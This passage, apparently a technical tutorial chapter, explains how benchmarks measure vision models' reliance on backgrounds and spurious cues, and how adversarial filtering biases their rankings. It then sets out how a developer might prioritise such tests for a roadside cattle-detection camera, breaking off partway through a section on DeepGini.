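Photographs of objects in rare settings are hard to find, so some researchers generate images instead. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw 113 kinds of object in 468 places, with prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly identified the object in 95.79% of these pictures, so the unusual scenes were not generally hard for it.

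The team then kept only pictures that four models, including this one, all misclassified, and people removed unsuitable ones. This left 3,764 pictures with varied backgrounds. In one, a plunger stands on a badminton court, and CLIP labels it a tennis racket. The table gives the accuracy of five models that were not among the four.

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | Selected scenes |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 72.1% | 10.5% |
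| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 52.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 71.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1% | 73.3% |

The last three models answer questions about pictures. They had to choose between the right label and the wrong label that CLIP ViT-L/14 favoured. Guessing would give 50%, so LLaVA's 52.9% is barely better than chance. LLaVA also uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to process pictures, so it shares a component with one of the four models used to select the test pictures.

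A control in the same study suggests that the selection process produced much of the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, keeping only those that all four models got wrong. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.1% on these photographs and 21.9% on the whole of ImageNet-D, which also includes unusual textures and materials. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 also did worse on the photographs than on ImageNet-D. Low scores on ImageNet-D are therefore not evidence that generated scenes are especially misleading.

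The generator also draws a new object for each scene. If a model misclassifies a plunger on a court, the tester can't check the same plunger in a bathroom, and so can't be sure that the court caused the error.

### Backgrounds built by optimisation

*ObjectCompose*, which generates new scenes around photographed objects, can also build adversarial ones. An inpainting version of Stable Diffusion fills the area outside the object's outline, guided by a text that starts as an automatic caption of the picture. The program then repeats these steps 30 times:

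1. Generate the picture and give it to a ResNet-50.
2. Compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Adjust the generator's internal values in the direction that raises the loss.

In symbols, the program looks for values *z* and *e* that maximise

*L*(*F*(*I*(*z*, *e*)), *y*),

where *z* is the partly generated picture in the generator's internal form, *e* is the numerical form of the text, *I* is the finished picture, *F* is the ResNet-50, *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss. Older attacks change the pixels directly and usually limit each change so that people barely notice it. This method has no such limit on the background, so the result can look very different from the original scene.

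The study used 1,000 pictures from 500 ImageNet categories. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for seven models of each type. EVA-CLIP is a version of CLIP trained with a more stable method.

| Background | ImageNet networks | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7 | 77.4 | 91.7 |
| Generated from the class name | 94.7 | 81.6 | 91.7 |
| Generated from the caption | 91.1 | 71.5 | 84.0 |
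| Generated from a colour prompt | 83.4 | 59.1 | 80.6 |
| Generated from a texture prompt | 81.6 | 58.9 | 80.1 |
| Optimised against ResNet-50 | 21.7 | 32.9 | 64.2 |

The caption row is the best baseline for the last row, because the optimisation starts from the same caption. For the ImageNet networks, generating a new background from the caption lowered accuracy by about 7 points, and the optimisation lowered it by another 69. These networks' accuracy in the first row is inflated, because the team chose photographs that they usually classified correctly. The team did not use CLIP to choose the photographs.

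The colour and texture rows are mildly adversarial, because the study reports the worst result from several prompts. On a larger set of 5,505 pictures, the four texture prompts gave the ImageNet networks average accuracies of 89.0%, 86.6%, 83.9% and 80.2%. Reporting only the lowest figure gives an accuracy almost 5 points below the average for the four prompts.

A model that does well on optimised backgrounds won't necessarily do well on ordinary ones. *ObjectCompose* also tested networks trained to resist small pixel changes. The more resistant networks did better on the optimised backgrounds, but ordinary generated backgrounds still lowered their accuracy considerably.

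### Checking that the pictures are fair

Selecting pictures that a model gets wrong also selects pictures with faulty labels. Suppose 1% of photographs have the wrong label and a model errs on 5% of the rest. If the model never happens to agree with a wrong label, then wrong labels account for about 17% of its apparent errors. Li and colleagues removed 127 pictures from ImageNet-A, even though people had already checked that collection by hand. One picture labelled "ambulance" showed no ambulance, and one labelled "lynx" also showed chairs, which are another category in the collection.

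Generated pictures also need a check that the editing has left the object intact. *ObjectCompose* ran this check on LANCE, an earlier method that edits photographs according to a text. LANCE's edits lowered the average accuracy of the seven ImageNet networks by 12.3 points. When the background was hidden in both sets of pictures, the networks scored 84.35% on the original objects and 71.57% on the edited ones, a difference of 12.8 points. Damage to the objects could therefore explain the whole drop.

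Human checks can confirm that an object is recognisable without confirming that the scene is likely. For ImageNet-D, 679 paid workers judged whether they could recognise the main object or use it as the named category, and agreement was 91.09%. An image of a bench in a swimming pool can pass this check. Such a scene may or may not matter to a developer, depending on where people will use the model, so the workers would need a separate question about how plausible the setting is.

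Automatic scores help even less with individual scenes. *ObjectCompose* used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two picture collections and is lower when they are more alike. The distance from ordinary ImageNet pictures was 31 for caption backgrounds and 68 for optimised ones. The optimised collection was therefore less like ImageNet, but the distance doesn't measure whether any one scene is plausible.

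### Ranking models on selected mistakes

Suppose two models each misclassify 20% of pictures and their errors are independent. If a tester keeps only the pictures that model A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although they are equally accurate overall. If the models shared weaknesses, B would score lower than 80%, but A would still score 0%.

This distortion is visible in ImageNet-A. The accuracies below come from Taesiri and colleagues.

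| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 9.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% |

ResNet-50 comes last, behind the much weaker AlexNet, because the collection was built from images that ResNet-50 misclassified. The newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, which would have placed it ahead of AlexNet. CLIP's large lead is better evidence of a real difference, since ViT-B/32 was also not used for filtering and scored only 9.6%.

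Optimised backgrounds have the same bias. In the *ObjectCompose* experiment, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 2.0%, while the other six ImageNet networks scored between 14% and 32%. The backgrounds therefore transfer well to other designs, but ResNet-50's last place doesn't measure its relative robustness, because the backgrounds were optimised against it.

The most systematic evidence comes from language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four sets of questions with each of 18 models in turn. Almost every model fell in the rankings on questions it had helped filter, and none rose. The choice of filtering model also changed the order of the other models.

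Stronger filters left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so ambiguous labels affected the results more. On one set with three possible answers, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and a few questions could change a model's rank. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to judge how hard a set is.

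Using several models as the filter spreads the disadvantage among them but doesn't remove ambiguous labels. To compare two particular models, a tester can filter the same pool twice and score each model on the pictures the other got wrong. In the example with two equally good models, both would score 80%. For optimised backgrounds, the tester can run the search against each model separately, with the same starting pictures and number of steps, and compare the success rates.

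## Finding background cues that nobody listed in advance

An adversarial search finds pictures that a model gets wrong, but it doesn't identify the cue behind the errors. A group test requires a cue chosen in advance, and crossing the labels with every possible cue isn't practical. Two labels and ten yes-or-no cues would make 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups, many of them too rare to photograph.

A tester can look through a small training set for scenery that often appears with a label. But vision-language models are trained on huge web collections, which outsiders often can't inspect. Even with access, labelling every cue would be impractical, as *Escaping the SpuriVerse* points out. The tester therefore has to find the cues from the model's features, its errors or its answers to well-chosen pictures.

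### Inspecting features and grouping errors

Singla and Feizi (2021) had people inspect a classifier's internal features for *Salient ImageNet*. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each class, find the few features that contribute most to the network's score for that class.
2. For each feature, collect the photographs of the class in which it is strongest.
3. Mark the region of each photograph that activates the feature.
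4. Ask people whether the marked region is part of the object or something else, such as the background or another object.

If people say that a feature important for "cow" responds to grass, grass becomes a candidate cue. The tester can then rank all the cow photographs by the feature's strength and compare the model's accuracy on the most and least grassy ones.

This method can find cues that nobody would have guessed, but people can check only a few features per class. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) found no spurious cue for nearly two thirds of ImageNet's classes. Those classes may still have spurious cues, because a cue could be spread over many features or sit in one that nobody inspected.

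*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from errors instead. It runs the classifier on labelled pictures and records each prediction. It then computes an embedding for each picture with a model such as CLIP, which places pictures and text in the same space. A clustering algorithm groups pictures with similar embeddings, labels and predictions, so one cluster might contain mostly cows that the classifier missed. Domino then subtracts the average embedding of all cows from the cluster's average and finds the phrase that best matches the difference, which might be "a cow on sand".

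The phrase is only a hypothesis about what causes the errors. Cows on beaches may also be further from the camera than other cows, and the phrase would be the same if distance caused the errors. The method also depends on what the embedding represents, and it can't group cows on beaches into a cluster if the test collection has almost none.

### Proposing cues and testing them

SpurLens asks a language model to guess the cues and then checks the guesses on photographs. For each object, it works as follows:

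1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear with the object. Filters remove duplicates, parts of the object (such as a laptop's screen) and things that are hard to detect (such as sunlight).
2. A detector that can search for anything named in words scores every photograph for each remaining cue.
3. For each cue, the program selects the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
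4. The vision-language model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is in each photograph.
5. The program subtracts the share of "yes" answers in the low-scoring photographs from the share in the high-scoring ones. It keeps the cue with the largest gap.

If all the photographs contain the object, the gap measures how much the cue helps the model find it. If none do, every "yes" is a false detection, which researchers often call a hallucination. LLaVA's strongest cue for "bird" in photographs without birds was a feeder.

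The table gives results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Each figure is the percentage of "yes" answers, averaged over object classes. The cue was chosen separately for photographs with and without the object.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
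| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

On 100 ImageNet classes, the models falsely detected the object in 5.2% to 18.8% of photographs with the cue and 0.2% to 1.9% of those without it.

The false detections are better evidence of reliance on context than the missed objects are. As with CounterAnimal, an object in an unusual place may be smaller or partly hidden, which would explain some of the misses but not the detection of an object that isn't there. The main risk is that an apparent false detection is a real object that nobody labelled, so Hosseini and colleagues left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls.

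Keeping only the largest gap makes the cues look somewhat stronger than they are. Suppose a model falsely detects an object in 2% of photographs and none of 20 proposed cues has any effect. With 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring photographs per cue, the largest of the 20 gaps would still average about 3.7 percentage points by chance, if the gaps were independent. Most of the gaps in the table are much larger, and Hosseini and colleagues also found that they exceeded a random baseline. A tester could avoid the bias by using half the photographs to choose the cue and the other half to measure its gap.

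The detector could introduce errors, since it may also rely on context. People who checked a sample of its results agreed with it 93% of the time on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. The method can't find a cue that GPT-4 doesn't propose or that the filters remove. Hosseini and colleagues say it is meant to find strong cues reliably, not the strongest one for every model, so its gaps shouldn't be used to rank models.

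To look for the source of the problem inside the models, they also trained a simple classifier on the output of a vision encoder, the part of a vision-language model that processes the picture before the language part receives it. The classifier found objects less often when the cue was missing, by an average of about 6 points, which is similar to the gap for the full Qwen2-VL model on the same collection. Some of the dependence on context therefore exists before the model produces any words.

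In another experiment, they deleted the patches that showed the object before the encoder processed them. Three models still reported the object in 35% to 40% of COCO pictures with the cue and 15% to 16% of those without it. The same models reported the object in only 2% to 4% of ordinary pictures that contained neither the object nor the cue. The missing patches may have revealed the object's outline, as the black silhouettes did in ImageNet-9, or the unusual input may have made the models less accurate.

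### Working back from GPT-4o's mistakes

SpurLens can test only whether an object is present. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from ordinary questions about pictures, so it can also find cues that mislead a model about an activity or the weather. For example, a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine may lead a model to answer that it is raining.

The team gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and narrowed down its errors in stages.

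| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All questions | 55,911 |
| Questions GPT-4o got wrong | 11,225 |
| Errors GPT-4o attributed to a spurious correlation | 1,717 |
| Errors human reviewers also attributed to one | 194 |
| Correlations confirmed with synthetic images | 124 |

Two team members checked the cues GPT-4o suggested and corrected them where necessary. This review was important because the prompt described the error as "most likely due to spurious correlation" and requested the two most likely cues.

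To confirm a cue, they had GPT-4o describe two scenes that shared the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. In the umbrella example, both scenes would be sunny, but only one would contain an umbrella. Stable Diffusion drew ten images from each description, which made 3,880 images for the 194 candidates and cost about $310. The team then tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on the images with and without the cue. They kept a candidate if adding the cue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

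Ten images per set is a small sample. If a model is right on 80% of images whether or not they contain the cue, chance alone will produce a drop of at least 30 points about 8% of the time. With three models whose errors are independent, at least one will show such a drop about 22% of the time. If all 194 cues were useless, about 42 would still pass. Since 124 passed, most are probably real, but the list very likely includes some false ones.

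The final benchmark contains the 124 original questions and, for each one, ten synthetic images that contain the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of all 15 models. The last column gives their accuracy on a control set of 1,240 questions drawn at random from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Original questions | Synthetic images with the cue | Random questions |
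|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 33.1 | 45.0 | 80.7 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 31.5 | 36.7 | 79.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 71.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.1 | 35.9 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1 | 43.3 | 78.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
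| Llama-3.2 11B | 25.3 | 29.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8 | 40.2 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 | 24.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

### How the selection affects the scores

Every model did worse than guessing on the original questions. The team chose questions with a wrong option that GPT-4o had already favoured, and a model that favours the same option will choose it more often than a random guesser would. The low scores therefore don't show that the models extract nothing from the pictures.

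GPT-4o comes last on these questions because the team kept only those it had answered incorrectly. It still scores above zero because its answers vary between attempts. It comes third on the synthetic images and the random questions, so its last place here is the same kind of distortion that put ResNet-50 last on ImageNet-A.

The synthetic images reduce this bias but don't remove it. A candidate was more likely to pass the final check if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max did badly on its images with the cue, and those images then became part of the benchmark. These three models' scores are therefore probably a little too low compared with those of the other twelve.

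The difference between the last two columns of scores also doesn't isolate the cues' effect. For o3 it is 35 points, but random questions differ from the selected ones in many ways besides the cue. The matched synthetic images without the cue would be a better control because they keep the question and the correct answer the same, but the main results don't include the 15 models' accuracy on those images.

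The final count also doesn't measure how common such errors are. The 124 correlations came from about 0.2% of the questions, but the team rejected every case it couldn't confirm and started from a single model's errors.

### Which of the cues are backgrounds

A low score on SpuriVerse doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies on the background. The benchmark sorts its cues into six categories.

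| Category | Example of the error |
|---|---|
| Visual predominance | Overlooking a person sitting in the corner because someone is jumping in the centre |
| Object co-occurrence | Answering that a person is skiing when they are walking with ski poles |
| Contextual cues | Answering that a person is wet because they are near a lake |
| Physical properties | Mistaking a scarf for a stuffed toy |
| Visual resemblance | Mistaking a mannequin for a person |
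| Spatial relationships | Answering that one person is kicking another because their legs are close together |

Only one of the benchmark's categories, "contextual cues", is mainly about scenery, and it makes up less than 28% of the correlations. Visual predominance accounts for 37.1%, object co-occurrence for 33.1%, and spatial relationships for only two correlations. The remaining 35 are split between contextual cues and two other categories.

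Co-occurring objects such as ski poles are also part of the context, although replacing the scenery behind a skier wouldn't test whether a model relies on them. Mistaking a mannequin for a person is different, because the misleading evidence is in the object region. A tester who wants to know about backgrounds should therefore score the contextual cues separately. Every model that the study compared by category was right less than half the time on these cues, but the sample is small.

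### Benchmarks that change the scene or ask about the evidence

Causal-HalBench tests reliance on context by pairing each picture with an edited, counterfactual version. It compares accuracy on the two versions for questions about objects in the surrounding scene and about absent objects. It also measures false detections of the counterfactual object. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for three models.

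| Model | Surrounding objects, original | Surrounding objects, edited | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.2% | 75.7% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 81.8% | 78.3% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.2% | 73.1% | 11.6% |

Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.1 points on surrounding objects and rose by 1.2 to 1.8 points on absent objects. These are changes in averages, so the number of changed answers may be considerably larger.

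*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) changed familiar subjects and asked models to count their parts, such as the stripes in a well-known shoe logo with one stripe added. The models often gave the usual number. Removing the background made their counts much more accurate, which suggests that the background had helped to trigger the memorised answer. This failure differs from misidentifying an object, since a model may miscount the stripes because it recognises the shoe.

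Each question in MM-SpuBench shows a model an object and asks which feature best identifies it. The options are one feature of the object and three spurious cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* objects that a model's answer may not match the feature it uses to recognise the object. A model could recognise a boat by its hull but answer that the water is the best clue, or it could know from text that hulls identify boats but rely on the water in practice. The benchmark therefore tests knowledge of relevant features more directly than it tests reliance on the background.

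### Warning the model about misleading cues

Once a tester has found a cue, the easiest remedy is to mention it in the prompt. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2 and LLaVA. The table shows how often the models falsely detected an object in pictures containing its cue.

| Prompt | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 9.5% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
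| Majority vote over several wordings | 8.6% | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| Describe the picture first | 4.0% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Focus on details and avoid misleading background cues | 16.4% | 15.1% | 24.6% |
| List of possible cues | 5.5% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| The strongest cue named | 4.8% | 10.3% | 9.5% |

The general warning made all three models worse. Asking for a description first reduced false detections, but the models then missed more real objects. When the usual cue was absent, Qwen2-VL found 82.3% of these objects, down from 91.9%, and LLaVA found 72.0%, down from 85.2%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the models answering "no" more often. Listing the possible cues also made Llama-3.2 miss more objects. It found only 63.2%, down from 84.7%.

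A warning worked better on SpuriVerse. The prompt told models that some features might be linked to the wrong options, and asked them to describe those features and then answer without using them.

| Model | Original questions, ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 25.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 35.5% | 33.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 51.6% |

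On random questions, the warning changed accuracy by no more than 2 points. GPT-4o's gain of 26 points is probably inflated, because the team selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong with an ordinary prompt, so almost any change could help. The other two models, which weren't used to select the questions, gained about 14 points.

The two studies used different models, questions and wordings, so it is unclear why the warning helped in one and hurt in the other. The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason, because it lets a model compare the evidence for each option. The SpuriVerse prompt also made the model name the suspicious features first. An instruction to ignore the background likewise improved Qwen3-VL's score on Waterbirds, which also has fixed options.

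### Training on examples of misleading cues

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* also tested whether further training on some misleading cues helps models with others. The team split the 124 correlations so that none appeared in both training and testing, and repeated the experiment with five different splits. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Llama-3.2 11B.

| Further training | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, random questions | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, random questions |
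|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Random questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Original questions with cues | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Synthetic images with cues | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Synthetic images and random questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

Training on the synthetic images roughly doubled accuracy on cues the models hadn't trained on. The study concludes that models can learn a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and looking at the whole scene. It also suggests that accuracy on random questions fell because the models had been relying on shortcuts to answer them.

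Both results could also have another explanation. The cue suggests the wrong answer in every synthetic training image, so a model could learn to reject the most obvious option. That would help with unseen cues in SpuriVerse and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious option is usually right. This would be a new shortcut, much like the one learned by the network trained on Mixed-Next, where each background pointed reliably to the wrong class. A tester could distinguish between the explanations by using images in which the cue is present and the obvious answer is correct. A model should do well on these images if it has learned to look at the whole scene, but badly if it has learned to avoid the obvious option.

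PURGE, the method introduced in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, uses both kinds of example in training. It divides pictures into a "retain" set, where the model should keep its answer, and a "forget" set, where the answer should become less likely. The study tried three ways of making the sets:

- PURGE-D masks the picture. The object alone goes into the retain set and the background alone into the forget set.
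- PURGE-H uses the model's behaviour. Questions it answers correctly go into the retain set and its mistakes into the forget set.
- PURGE-M uses proposed cues, much as SpurLens does. Pictures of the object without the cue go into the retain set, and pictures of the cue without the object go into the forget set.

In PURGE-M, for example, a picture of a bird without a feeder teaches the model to keep answering "yes" to "Is there a bird?", and a picture of a feeder without a bird teaches it to stop. The simplest way to make an answer less likely is to keep lowering its probability, but nothing limits that process, and it can damage the rest of the model. The study's most successful version instead uses a penalty proportional to

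log(1 + (*P*_new / *P*_old)^β),

where *P*_old is the probability that the original model gave the unwanted answer, *P*_new is its current probability, and β controls how sharply the penalty changes. As *P*_new falls towards zero, the penalty also approaches zero, so the pressure to change the model fades once it has stopped giving the answer.

The study then asked about objects that were absent from pictures with suggestive context. The table gives the rate of false detections.

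| Pictures without the object | Before | PURGE-D | PURGE-H | PURGE-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 61.2% | 12.3% | 18.1% | 21.4% |
| Object removed and the hole filled | 64.8% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Cue present | 56.0% | 14.9% | 17.3% | 19.8% |

A model that always answered "no" would score 0% in this table, so the results also need checking on pictures that do contain the object. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, the share of present objects that LLaVA identified rose from 54.5% to 96.2% after PURGE-M, so the model hadn't simply become more reluctant to answer "yes".

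The starting figure of 54.5% is surprisingly low, though, given that a version of the same LLaVA model found about 80% of COCO objects in the SpurLens experiments even without their strongest cue. The pictures and prompts differ, but some of PURGE's improvement may come from training the model to answer this type of question rather than removing its reliance on context. Training on the same questions with randomly assigned retain and forget sets would help separate these two effects.

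PURGE left the vision encoder unchanged. This fits the earlier finding that retraining only a network's last layer can be enough, because the features already contain good evidence about the object. It also means that the encoder's output can depend on context, as Hosseini and colleagues measured, without that dependence determining the final answer.

The method introduced few new errors in the tests where the study compared individual answers. On 2,400 MM-SpuBench questions, it corrected 464 of LLaVA's wrong answers and made 18 right answers wrong. These counts imply that accuracy rose from 59.7% to 78.3%. However, another table in the study gives 71.9% for LLaVA after PURGE-M, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The new errors on MM-SpuBench and two other benchmarks mostly involved small, distant or partly hidden objects, for which context is often useful evidence.

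On Waterbirds, PURGE-M improved worst-group accuracy only slightly over ordinary further training. A CLIP model reached 79.6% with PURGE-M, compared with 77.1% after ordinary training on the study's version of the data. Published baselines for the dataset vary by much more than this. Average accuracy rose more, from 81.3% to 90.9%.

### Consistency in newer models

A model can do well on average and still fail when a familiar question changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 easy questions, arranged in families of four closely related versions. In one picture question, the model has to count the coffee mugs that aren't steaming.

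The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Models had improved significantly on the benchmark over the preceding six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

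Much of the drop comes from the stricter scoring. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent errors will get four questions in a row right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time, so the drop doesn't show that the changes between versions were especially confusing.

The benchmark doesn't isolate the background, so these scores can't show how much the newest models rely on it. But its scoring method would suit a background test. A tester could put the same object in four scenes and count it as recognised only if the model names it in all four. This score falls as the number of scenes grows, like the worst-case figures from adversarial searches, so models can be compared only if they are tested on the same scenes.

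## Choosing which tests to run before deployment

Developers rarely have the time or money to test every object on every background. They can use composites and other cheap tests to find the combinations that look risky, then spend real photographs and expert labels on those where a failure would matter. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the intended rule and the conditions of use.
2. List the combinations of object and background, including backgrounds with no object.
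3. Estimate how often each combination occurs in training and in use.
4. Screen the combinations with a cheap test.
5. Rank them by expected harm, and add any rare case that could do severe harm.
6. Set the pass mark, then test on new pictures that the developers have never used.

### From the intended rule to a list of combinations

Suppose a developer is building roadside cameras that warn drivers about loose cattle. The intended rule is to report a cow whenever one is visible, whatever it is standing on. A separate part of the system works out whether the cow is on the road, so changing the background doesn't change the correct label. The conditions of use are fixed cameras on country roads, by day and night and in all seasons, with cows 10 to 80 metres away. The distances matter because faraway cows look small, and the background had a much larger effect on small objects in the composite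 tests.

The developer then draws up a grid, which might have rows for adult cows, calves and no cow, and columns for grass verge, asphalt, snow and tunnel. The "no cow" row tests for false alarms, which a model that relies on grass may raise in empty pastures. The developer can use methods for finding unlisted cues to add more columns, such as feeding troughs.

People can estimate how often each background occurs in use by labelling the backgrounds in a random sample of pictures from the cameras. This takes no special expertise, and the developer can start before training a model. The same method gives the frequencies in the training data. A combination of object and background that is rare in training but common in use deserves the most suspicion. If the developer starts from a vision-language model with undisclosed training pictures, the training frequencies are unknown and more combinations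 need screening.

The choice of test depends on what could go wrong.

| Possible failure | Cheap screen | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses the object on an unusual background | Composites with typical and unusual backgrounds | New photographs of the object in those places |
| The model reports an object that isn't there | Existing pictures of empty scenes | Empty scenes from the places of use |
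| The model fails at a new site | Leave each training site out of training in turn | Pictures from sites that played no part in development |
| Someone chooses a background to cause an error | Search a fixed pool of backgrounds | Search with the access and time an attacker would have |

### Running the screen

For the cattle cameras, the developer cuts 400 cows out of existing photographs and pastes each one into a different pasture, onto asphalt and into a road tunnel, at the sizes the cameras will record. The pasture composites are the control, like Mixed-Same in ImageNet-9. Suppose the model misses 6% of the cows in pastures, 15% on asphalt and 25% in tunnels. Asphalt then raises the miss rate by 9 percentage points, and tunnels raise it by 19.

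This is precise enough for a screen. If 44 cows go from recognised to missed when they move from pasture to asphalt, and 8 go the other way, the standard error of the difference is

√(44 + 8 − 36² / 400) / 400 ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

The cost is also low. The SpuriVerse team paid about 8 cents per generated image, so even generating all 1,200 test pictures would cost around $100.

The screen doesn't give the error rate on real roads, because pasting causes errors of its own. As a rough correction, the developer can take the error rate on ordinary photographs of cows on verges, say 1%, and add the increase caused by each background. This gives estimates of 10% for asphalt and 20% for tunnels. The estimates assume that a background raises the error rate by as much in a photograph as in a composite, which may be wrong, but they are good enough for deciding what to test next.

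### Ranking three combinations

The expected harm from a combination is its frequency times its error rate times the severity of an error. The severities below are in arbitrary units, with missing a cow on the verge set to 1.

| Combination | Expected cows per year | Estimated error rate | Cost of an error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a grass verge | 9,000 | 1% | 1 | 90 |
| Cow on asphalt | 990 | 10% | 5 | 495 |
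| Cow in a road tunnel | 10 | 20% | 20 | 40 |

Asphalt comes first by a wide margin, although cows are nine times as common on verges. Ranking by error rate alone would have put tunnels first, and ranking by frequency alone would have put verges first. The developer should therefore spend most of the budget for new photographs on cows on asphalt, at different sites and times of day.

The value of another test depends on how much it could change the estimate, as well as on the expected harm. If the developer already has thousands of labelled photographs of cows on verges, another hundred would hardly change the estimate. The figure for tunnels comes only from composites and could be badly wrong, so a few real photographs could be very informative.

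### When a rare case should come first

Tunnels come last in the table, but the model would still miss about two cows in tunnels every year. If a driver who gets no warning there could be killed, the developer shouldn't accept those misses just because misses on asphalt cause more harm in total. Multiplying the numbers implies that enough minor incidents are as bad as one death, and many people would reject that.

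The ranking also depends on a guessed cost. If the cost for tunnels were 50 instead of 20, they would rank above verges, and at 250 they would rank above asphalt. The frequency of a rare combination is also uncertain. If a sample of 1,000 pictures contains no tunnels, tunnels could still make up about 0.3% of the pictures the model sees in use.

A sensible rule is to test a combination, regardless of its product, if an error could cause death or irreversible harm that nothing else in the system is likely to prevent. Such a combination needs its own maximum error rate, so that good results on other combinations can't offset its failures.

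With only ten cows a year in tunnels, ordinary use won't supply enough photographs. The developer could lead cows through a closed tunnel, but may still be unable to collect enough independent cases. The developer could instead stop relying on the model in tunnels, for example by adding a heat sensor or excluding tunnels from the approved conditions of use.

### Why DeepGini ranks confident errors last

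Once the cameras are running, the developer may have a million unlabelled pictures and enough money to label a few thousand. Software engineers have developed automatic methods for choosing which to label first. One of the best known comes from Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*. If a classifier gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N to its *N* labels, a picture's DeepGini score is

1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*_N²).

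This is the probability that two labels drawn at random according to the classifier's probabilities would differ. The score is highest when the classifier gives every label the same probability. For two labels:

- A 50/50 prediction scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5.
- A 98/2 prediction scores 1 − (0.98² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.04.

The tester labels the pictures with the highest scores first. The calculation needs only the classifier's output, so it is fast and works on a model whose internal features are hidden. In a test on handwritten digits, Feng and colleagues found that the scores ranked misclassified pictures near the top.

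The weakness is that a shortcut can make a model confidently wrong. Suppose the cattle developer has 1,000 unlabelled pictures:

| Pictures | Prediction | DeepGini score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 blurred scenes | 50/50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 940 clear, typical scenes | 97/3 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 10 cows on asphalt, labelled "no cow" | 98/2 | 0.04 | 10 |

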